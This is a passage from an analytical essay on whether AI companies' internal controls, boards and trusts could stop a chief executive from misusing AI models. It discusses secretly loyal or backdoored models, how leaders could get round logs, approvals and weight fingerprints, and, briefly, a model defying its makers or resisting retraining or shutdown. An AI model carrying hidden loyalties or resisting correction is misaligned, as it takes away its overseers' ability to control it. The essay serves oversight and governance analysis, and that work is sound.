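If *E* stays the same, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

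If researchers worked ten times faster, a company could do the same work with smaller teams, and fewer people would know about any one project. The speed-up, which Cotra compares to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, doesn't by itself remove anyone who could refuse. Anthropic warns in its filing that, as it relies more on Claude, it "may lose visibility across certain processes". That warning is about human understanding in general, but potential witnesses could lose visibility too.

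People still do much of the work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Giving a model a broad loyalty that stays hidden for years would probably take this kind of judgement, because no automatic test can confirm that the loyalty will stay hidden. Simpler abuses, such as using a helpful-only model for an executive's private project, need much less.

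### Whether the model itself could refuse

If AI systems take over the work of employees, they might also take over the job of refusing. Anthropic makes this argument in its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The January 2026 version notes that power grabs have historically needed "many human hands" and says Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to play a similar role to human refusal. Claude is supposed to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Signs of legitimacy include a fair process, continuing accountability and openness. OpenAI has a similar document for its own models, the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026.

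A model has some advantages over an employee in refusing an executive. It has no salary or career to lose, and all its copies share the same training, so an executive who gets a firm refusal from one copy can't simply switch to a more compliant one.

An executive whose request a model refuses can reword it and try again. If the model refuses an improper order 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, so this figure is only illustrative. An engineer who refuses also remembers the request and may talk about it, while the only record of a model's refusal may be a log that leadership controls. In its January constitution, Anthropic asks Claude, for the time being, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic is cautious because a model can misread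 a situation or be tricked, but this means Claude can replace only part of what a human witness does.

Models may also find it hard to recognise an improper order. Researchers build secretly loyal models to test whether auditors can detect them, so a request to create one may be part of valuable safety work. A model given only the request can't tell whether the board has approved the project or what will happen to the result. *AI-enabled coups* points out that leaders often do have the right to give orders, and that laws, norms and instructions can conflict. It adds that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems to comply.

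The most serious objection is that the company's leaders decide how to train the model. They can rewrite the constitution, train a new version that obeys, or use a helpful-only version that the company already has for testing. A single decision therefore gets around thousands of copies that refuse. This is a purer common-cause failure than that of two reviewers with the same boss, because the reviewers might still disagree with each other.

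The objection is weaker while people still do the training. A chief executive who wants to remove a model's refusal has to ask engineers to do it, which is a more suspicious request than most. Each engineer who hears it is a potential witness, and the change leaves records. If the model refuses, the chief executive therefore has to involve staff in what would otherwise have been a private request to an AI system. This protection is much weaker if the chief executive can already use a helpful-only model without supervision, and it would largely disappear if such a model could do the retraining alone.

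Some people worry that a model trained to defy its makers will be hard to control. The model might misclassify a routine correction as an abuse of power, or a misaligned model might use the same reasoning to protect its goals. If the company couldn't retrain or shut down its model, it would have guarded against a rogue executive by taking on the risk of a rogue AI.

Under Anthropic's January constitution, Claude can refuse to take part in something as a "conscientious objector", but it shouldn't deceive people, sabotage their work, or resist being retrained or shut down. If Anthropic engaged in extreme misconduct through its official processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but the same limits would still apply.

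A model that declines an order but accepts retraining resolves much of the worry about control, but it is a weaker check on leadership because it can delay a determined chief executive but not stop one. Giving the model the power to resist would be a poor solution as long as developers can't reliably verify its goals. Instead, someone other than the chief executive could control who may retrain the model and who may use the versions that don't refuse.

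## Internal controls meant to bind the chief executive

In version 3.4 of its RSP, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic advises the whole industry that a developer's security should eventually hold against its own chief executive. But under the same policy, Anthropic's chief executive makes most of the company's decisions about risk.

### A recommendation without a commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out safeguards for each threshold of AI ability. At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require an internal usage policy, along with compartments, controls or monitoring that make the policy hard for employees and contractors to get around, "up to and including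 the company's CEO".

This differs greatly from Anthropic's position in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic was then concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and it reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model barely changed that risk. Their small number is less reassuring if the concern is that company leadership will take over the models, because a chief executive could do that alone.

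In the new wording, Anthropic still doesn't specify who should control the usage policy or who may authorise a change to a model.

Anthropic's passage on the chief executive is one of its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations", which it separates from what it plans to do itself. The company says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally and unconditionally, because a developer that paused alone to add safeguards might let less careful rivals take the lead. That argument is serious for expensive measures, such as security that can withstand the best-equipped governments, but less convincing for controls on executives. Requiring a second approval before a handful of executives can reach the weights would take very little research time. Compartments that also hold against the most privileged engineers would take more, since those engineers work on the systems all day.

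Anthropic makes a firmer promise in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument along the lines of its recommendations. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will match their overall level of protection. The first situation looks unlikely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

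Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold. The RSP requires Anthropic's Risk Reports to cover whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standard. The last report came out in August, and the longest permitted interval is six months, so by February 2027 Anthropic should be telling the public whether it meets a standard that includes controls on Amodei.

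Anthropic's August report is little help here because it covers only misalignment that emerges by itself, not a loyalty that somebody deliberately trains into a model. Anthropic judged the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low. thezvi guessed that "low" was right but doubted part of the reasoning, because a person could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse.

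### The plan to log everything

Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold relies on records. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, sets 1 January 2027 as the target date for "eyes on everything", the goal of having AI search the logs of all critical development work. One stated purpose is to make sure that insiders haven't manipulated a model's training.

If the system works, it could catch an executive as well as an engineer, and an AI that reads every record has no career to protect. But the system would only monitor people, while the industry-wide recommendation also covers restricting what they can do. The public roadmap doesn't mention the chief executive or identify who will receive the alerts. If an alert about an executive goes to a security team that reports to that executive, the company will have better evidence than WorldCom had but much the same difficulty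 acting on it.

The roadmap's goals are also not hard commitments. Anthropic promises to publicly grade its progress and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. It has openly reported mixed results so far. It finished a goal on testing its own safeguards more than two months early, but moved the deadline for designing an extremely secure research environment from May to September 2026 to free people for broader security work. It says it then broadly achieved that goal.

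In October Anthropic also stopped routinely running a check that bears directly on secret loyalties. The check reviewed a representative sample of the data and rewards used in the later stages of training to see whether they matched the company's constitution for Claude. Anthropic stopped because neither the original process nor a recent re-run found anything that existing reviews weren't already catching. That is a sensible reason to drop a check for common mistakes, but a check for rare, deliberate tampering will find nothing in most years even if it works perfectly, and a sample could easily miss a small amount of planted data. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had a bad motive. The decision shows that a company can remove a safeguard publicly and for good reasons, without anybody having to override anything.

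### Who decides under the policy

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the company goes ahead with developing or deploying the models. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that helps choose directors.

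The board and the LTBT have to approve a report only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. It makes sense to require their approval here, since a chief executive under commercial pressure will find this argument attractive. But somebody first has to decide whether the argument plays a major role, and the policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret its terms. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would rather not ask the board, they could write a report that relies on other arguments.

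The officer could still be a real check on the chief executive, because both have to approve the report. But the policy doesn't specify who can appoint or dismiss the officer, which matters more than the officer's title. If the chief executive has that power, the two approvals aren't independent, much like those of two reviewers with the same boss.

Employees can report suspected breaches of the RSP anonymously and choose among several recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. When a complaint concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The RSP doesn't require this for complaints about the chief executive. Directors get quarterly updates on every report of noncompliance, substantiated or not, so they should eventually learn of such a complaint, though possibly months later and in management's words.

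Anthropic also has a separate policy on these reports. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that an earlier version covered only suspected breaches of the RSP and left other misconduct to policies that weren't yet public. According to Anthropic, a February 2026 version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The limit to RSP breaches matters because controls on the chief executive are only a recommendation, so a chief executive who avoided them might not be breaching the RSP.

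Protecting information from employees can weaken the check on leadership, as a change Anthropic made in July shows. The company used to promise the full, unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because, it says, the company is growing and some of the material is very sensitive. This reduces the number of people who could steal the material, but also the number who could notice that leadership had left something out. Still, 200 is far more people than a chief executive could easily keep quiet.

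The strongest limit on Amodei as chief executive is that he can't rewrite the RSP alone. He and the officer propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT, and Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of what changed. But the policy gives nobody else the task of proposing changes, so directors who wanted tighter limits on him would have to ask him to draft them or go outside the usual procedure. The RSP also doesn't contain the detailed rules on who can access which systems, and it doesn't require the board to approve changes to those rules.

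Some of Anthropic's newest restraints depend on the chief executive's own word. Lotz reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work. The 14-day wait could help guard against secret loyalties, because it gives people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Until that happens, Amodei or a later chief executive can presumably shorten the wait easily.

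### Designs that would bind an executive

A company that wanted to go further could start by having the board alone appoint, pay and dismiss the person who must approve access to the weights, changes to training data and any use of helpful-only models. The chief executive could then no longer get an improper request through by promoting a friendlier approver. In the earlier example, one such reviewer cut the executive's success rate to a tenth.

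The approval has to be part of the system as well as the rulebook. If administrators who work for the chief executive can grant access without the approver, then an order to an administrator is enough. Cryptography can help with stored weights. The company encrypts the file and splits the key into *n* shares, so that any *k* of them rebuild the key and any smaller number reveal nothing. If leadership and its subordinates hold *s* shares, they can't open the file alone as long as

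*s* < *k*

The outside holders can't open it alone either if *n* − *s* < *k*. Both conditions are met if there are four shares, any three can open it, and two are held inside the management chain and two outside. Any three holders must then include someone from each side, and the other three can still open it if one holder is unavailable.

Leadership could still get around this control in several ways. The key protects the weights only in storage. A computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls that computer may be able to copy them from its memory. The chief executive could define a new project so that it falls outside the approver's authority, or give the approver so few staff that they depend on summaries from engineering. An approver who knows little about model training may also approve a harmful change because its description sounds plausible.

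Requiring outside approval also has a drawback, since the approver might be slow or wrong. The company can limit the harm by requiring approval only for actions that increase danger, such as copying weights or removing a model's safeguards. Nobody should need outside approval to pause a training run or shut down a cluster during an attack.

To protect its records, a company can send a copy of each log entry to an outside custodian as soon as it is written. If every entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, deleting or altering an old entry creates a mismatch that the custodian can locate. WorldCom's executives kept auditors out of the ledger by controlling access to it, which would have been much harder if someone else had held a copy. To protect trade secrets, the custodian could store the entries encrypted, with the board holding the key.

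Outside custody of the logs stops an executive from destroying or editing evidence, but it does nothing about events that are never logged. Leadership could exempt a cluster from logging or cancel the custodian's contract. If every machine had to send regular signals, gaps in the logs would at least be visible, but someone would still have to check for them and be free to report them. A custodian subject to a company veto could hold perfect evidence and be unable to show it to anyone. Jurkovic and colleagues expect their future reviews to be free of the terms that gave Anthropic a veto over the last one.

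A fingerprint of a model's weights can expose secret changes to the model, as long as an executive can't also replace the original fingerprint. To prevent that, the company can give copies of the fingerprint to the board, the outside testers and the custodian when safety testing begins.

Part of this technology already exists. Anthropic reported in October that it had built a prototype that runs on its live systems and checks that a model's answers come from a specific set of weights. This goes beyond checking a file on disk because it tests what is running. Anthropic also began signing all text that passes to and from its models internally, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault.

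A leader could tamper with the model before the tests, or present an altered model as a routine update and have it fingerprinted again. The checks would not detect a second copy on machines outside the checking system. They would also miss theft, because a stolen copy has the same fingerprint as the original. The instructions that caused Grok's problems in 2025 were in its system prompt, so a fingerprint of the weights alone would not have changed. The company would need to fingerprint prompts and filters as well.

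The easiest of these designs to adopt is to give executives no standing access to the model weights. Leaders seldom have a technical reason to work with the weights, so a company can limit them to the same temporary grants of access that Anthropic planned for engineers. The rule also protects the company from anyone who steals an executive's password.

The rule against private access matters most for helpful-only models, because a chief executive without such access has to ask a person or a model that might refuse. The obvious ways for chief executives to get around the rule are to approve their own temporary access, have a deputy hold it, or set up an "executive pilot" with a plausible purpose. The rule therefore adds little unless the approver is also outside the chief executive's control.

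Companies could test how well these controls work. Anthropic's plans in 2024 included simulated attacks by insiders, and a board could commission a similar exercise in which the improper request arrives in the chief executive's name. The share of staff who complied would provide a measured figure to replace the invented 50% in the earlier example. A chief executive who knew about the test could warn the staff, as Wackenhut's managers warned the guards at Y-12, so the directors would have to keep the date to themselves.

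### Whether removable controls are worth having

All of these designs face the objection that a chief executive with the authority to install a control usually has the authority to remove it. The control would then restrain only leaders who would behave well without it.

Researchers at Forethought, which published *AI-enabled coups*, reply that removing these controls takes effort and attracts attention, and that many abuses would be opportunistic. A leader who wants to remove an approver or disable a log must first give orders, invent a reason and alert people. A leader who has planned for years may accept that, but one who gives in to temptation during a crisis or a fight with the board may find that the opportunity has passed.

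The two halves of this reply do different work. Let *q* be the share of tempted leaders who give up when a control stands in their way, and *v* the chance that dismantling the control alerts somebody who then stops the act. The share of leaders who succeed is

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *v*)

If 70% give up and removal alerts an effective opponent half of the time, 15% succeed. If nobody can act on the alert, 30% succeed, which is still much better than having no control. But if only 20% give up and removal alerts an effective opponent 10% of the time, 72% succeed, and the control has achieved little. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for AI companies.

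The corporate cases somewhat support the idea that abuse is often opportunistic. According to Platformer, Musk's posts did poorly one night, and engineers had his multiplier running by the next afternoon. A rule requiring an outside signature for any single-account exemption might have delayed it until tempers cooled. WorldCom's executives also seem to have improvised as the accruals ran out, though each new quarter gave them time to dismantle any controls in their way.

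The claim that removing a control has serious consequences looks weaker. When WorldCom's controller had the internal auditors locked out of part of the accounting system, the employee in charge of access complied and the fraud went on for almost another year. xAI restored Grok's "politically incorrect" instruction within days, in full public view. In 2025, Anthropic announced its exclusion of sophisticated insiders as a minor revision to a footnote. These episodes differ greatly in seriousness, and the last was not an abuse, but visibility alone had few consequences in any of them. thezvi has come to expect that if a model technically crosses a safety threshold in a way that seems harmless, the AI company will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

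Removable controls can also do harm by making people feel safe. Sagan warned that guards may take more risks because they have more colleagues. Similarly, directors and regulators could stop asking questions once they read that a company has bound its chief executive. Such controls should therefore be described modestly, but they are still worth having. Executives lose little by giving up direct access to weights, and a leader who expects never to misuse a model can agree to the limit now, partly to bind their successors.

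The Forethought reply therefore works reasonably well for impulsive abuses, but for planned ones it depends on other people. A company can help by making sure those people learn quickly when a control is removed. Under the RSP, Anthropic must track and report any noteworthy departure from a safeguard it has described in a Risk Report, but it can generally wait until the next report, which may be six months away. An automatic message to every director on the day someone weakens a control on executives would cost almost nothing, and it would reach people with the authority to reverse the change before the chief executive had much time to exploit it.

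## Board oversight

Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which no employee can do. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual chain of authority in an American company, in which stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the leadership team, and that team hires and manages everyone else.

### What directors can do to a chief executive

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts the board in charge of the business. Directors appoint the chief executive, set the pay, and can normally dismiss the chief executive by majority vote without proving misconduct. They can ask for any record they need to do their job, question staff, and hire their own lawyers or technical experts. They can also set up committees, such as an audit committee that internal auditors may report to. A committee on AI safety could interview engineers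 without the chief executive present.

The board's powers could satisfy all three requirements for a check on leadership, but information is usually the weak point. Most directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year and read papers that management prepares. WorldCom's directors did not know about the false entries for three years, but acted within weeks of learning about them.

Directors have a legal duty to make some effort to learn what is happening inside their company. In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. A stockholder sued the directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety: no committee, no regular discussion and no rule requiring managers to pass on warnings. An AI company's directors might face a similar claim if they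 never asked who could access the model weights. But the duty is modest, and directors who set up a reporting system and then receive misleading reports through it have generally met it.

A board's independence depends mainly on who elects the directors and what they would lose by opposing the chief executive. A majority vote is enough to dismiss the chief executive, but the company also has to keep operating afterward. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week, after most employees had threatened to quit.

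### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board looked unusually independent at the time. A nonprofit controlled the for-profit business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. The directors announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only just before the public announcement.

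Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board instead replaced the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in Altman's removal. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

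Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Murati. He sent it only to the independent directors because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussion disappear. If their accounts are right, the directors got this information because senior staff went around the chief executive.

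The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, and concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused it. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the directors had moved fast, without warning important partners, carrying out a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board the same month OpenAI published the summary.

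The summary and Toner's account can both be true. A board with no particular safety complaint may still be unable to oversee safety if it no longer believes the chief executive's answers.

The employees and Microsoft couldn't outvote the directors, but together they could leave the board in charge of an almost empty company. Many employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Others may have thought the board was wrong, and the board had given them little reason to think otherwise. The episode therefore doesn't prove that directors can never remove a popular chief executive. The board might have succeeded with published evidence, a successor who had already agreed to serve and a prior conversation with Microsoft. But these preparations would have made it more likely that Altman heard about the plan and organised his supporters first.

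Staff would probably also be less loyal to a chief executive whom the board had caught stealing a model than to one it had vaguely accused of a lack of candour. They can threaten to leave to oppose a chief executive as well as to support one. As AI systems take over more of the work, that threat will matter less, and control of those systems during a dispute will matter more. A board that votes for dismissal will then need someone who believes the vote is valid and is ready to cut off the former chief executive's access within minutes.

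### OpenAI after the restructuring

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman among its members. In September 2024 the company removed him from the committee, made it independent of management and gave it the power to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair.

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, and Microsoft received about 27%. According to Fortune (2026), the Foundation kept control because it can appoint every director.

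The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to stop the conversion, but they agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI accepted conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he can observe the company's board meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

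The observer's seat lets the committee learn about the company without relying on Altman's summaries. The Foundation board's independence is more doubtful, because it had almost the same members as the company's board when the restructuring took effect, and Altman sat on both. If the Foundation's directors had replaced the company's board, most of them would have been removing themselves from it. The committee can halt a release, but that power does little to stop a leader from misusing a model privately, which doesn't require releasing it.

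A scholar whom Fortune interviewed doubts that the new guardians are "really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". He argues that the 2023 board hurt both investors and the mission it was supposed to protect, since Altman is still at OpenAI and many people who cared more about safety have left. He may be too harsh on the directors, who couldn't know how the staff would react, and one of them, D'Angelo, was still on the board two years later. But a failed attempt to remove a chief executive tends to leave that executive stronger, because the directors who tried it lose their seats and their successors know what happened to them.

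In 2026 the board as well as executives had heard the security concerns that AsiaOne described, but for a long time little seems to have come of them. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September only after its models had attacked other organisations, so outsiders can learn little from that decision about whether the committee could stop a release that Altman wanted.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

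At OpenAI, a foundation appoints the directors. Anthropic instead lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees and a special class of stock, choose most of its directors. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Anthropic's board picked the first five in 2023, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) add in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must first consult the directors and the chief executive. The three are lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, so they know its terms well but are hardly neutral about its merits.

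The trust has less control over the board than its majority of seats suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, lists seven seats as of early October. Common stockholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors elected one director, and the trust was entitled to elect four. But one of the trust's seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, leaving three trust directors and three others. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei presumably couldn't have used this power to save his own job, but he could have used it to defeat a new limit on executives' access to models. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November for its stock-market listing, describes the trust's directors as a majority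 of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats.

Even a full board would leave little room for hesitation. Suppose the other three directors all support the chief executive, and each of the trust's four would vote for dismissal with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest. All four votes are necessary, so the dismissal passes with probability

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

If the trust chose five of the seven directors, any four of them would be enough, and the figure would rise to 74%. Real directors talk before they vote, so these figures only illustrate how much one seat can matter. The trust can also replace a reluctant director with someone firmer, though this takes time and warns the chief executive.

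Trustees have a broad right to request information from the company. Morley and colleagues list exceptions, such as to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. These exceptions are sensible, but the company decides when they apply, and in practice the people making that decision may be the ones the trustees are asking about.

Anthropic strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust's oversight in version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 29 April 2026. The trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, so management can't simply assign the review to a friendly firm. The company must also brief the trust regularly. However, the review may come late. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lets reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do and gives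 them 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive has already made his decision.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. According to the company's documents, however, the trust gets advance notice of certain actions and would then have to rely on its directors to prevent them. loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example of such an action. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing. The trust could use this arrangement to remove a chief executive over several weeks, but not quickly enough to stop one from copying a model the same day.

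Only one of the five original trustees remains, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Those who left include Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organisation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant in late October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This may be less of a drawback than it sounds for restraining a chief executive, because people who have run large institutions may recognise an abuse of authority sooner than a machine-learning researcher would.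 They can also hire technical advisers, though they need to know what to ask them.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to undo it. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change its terms as of 2023. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so until the trust gained its majority on the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent, and the required share would grow over time.

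Anthropic hadn't published the thresholds, and critics questioned how effective the trust could be without them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the possibility that investors could override it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreements behind the trust and the founders' voting company became public in October 2026 as exhibits to the IPO filing. Mowshowitz concludes from his reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees.

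The founders' part of this power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Public investors share the other 49.9%. Issuing more stock can't dilute the Class F vote, and Lichtenberg reports that each founder could give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say in how the Class F votes are cast. The structure takes effect when the company lists its shares.

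Amodei doesn't control that share alone. He needs the support of three of the other six founders to cast the Class F vote his way, and if no majority of the founders can agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Without the share he would have very few votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* cites a report that he owns only about 2% of Anthropic. He also has some votes through irrevocable proxies from two charities that own stock, as Rijo found in the exhibits. The check on Amodei requires some of the founders to oppose him after years of working together. This resembles the two reviewers with the same boss, except that friendship rather than rank would discourage dissent.

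Employees also hold a special class of stock, Class E, which lets them vote only on certain matters. Requiring their agreement protects the trust from the founders, but it would offer little protection in a crisis like OpenAI's, when more than 90% of the staff sided with the chief executive. Employees who join a competitor lose the stock and their vote with it, even if they left in protest.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. She also chairs the board. She could be honest in both roles and still find it very hard to lead an inquiry into her brother. The committee on safety and risk looks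 more independent. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and both hold seats that the trust fills.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their voting company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make it hard for a hostile buyer to take over the board quickly, but they could also slow the replacement of directors who defer too much to a chief executive.

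Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. That has not yet been tested. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has chosen directors, but it has never publicly used them to oppose management.

### Founders who hold most of the votes

At some of Anthropic's competitors the person whom the board oversees can replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chairman of Meta, and he holds about 61% of the votes, according to its 2025 proxy statement, with roughly 13% of the shares. He can do this because his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. If the founder's shares make up a fraction *b* of the total, the founder's portion of the vote is

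10*b* / (10*b* + 1 − *b*)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares to hold a majority of the votes. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then vote them out and have a new board reinstate him.

Alphabet, which owns Google, is different. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai. The board can dismiss him as long as the founders don't object, so he answers to two people with the power and independence to remove him. Nobody has comparable power over the founders, although neither has a majority without the other.

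xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, and the company's filings with regulators have put his share of the votes at more than three-quarters. A director who objected to something he ordered at xAI could question him, resign or alert the public, but couldn't remove him.

| Company | Who can elect most of the directors | Founders' share of general votes |
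|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | No controlling share |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 50.1% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Just over 50% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | More than 75% |

Founder control at an AI company has a serious argument behind it, because investors who can replace the board may push it to release a model early. Anthropic says it chose its own structure to protect its mission. But the votes that protect a founder from impatient investors also protect the founder from everyone else. Anthropic's structure partly separates these protections, since its founders can defeat a stockholders' revolt but still face a board they mostly didn't choose.

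Investors are unlikely to insist on changes. Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Those returns give investors a good reason to accept founder control, but they don't measure the risk that a founder will misuse an AI model. Most of the loss from such misuse would fall on people who own no shares.

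### The board's place in safety frameworks

A board can make up for some of these weaknesses by specifying in advance which safety decisions need its approval. The natural place to list them is the developer's frontier safety framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

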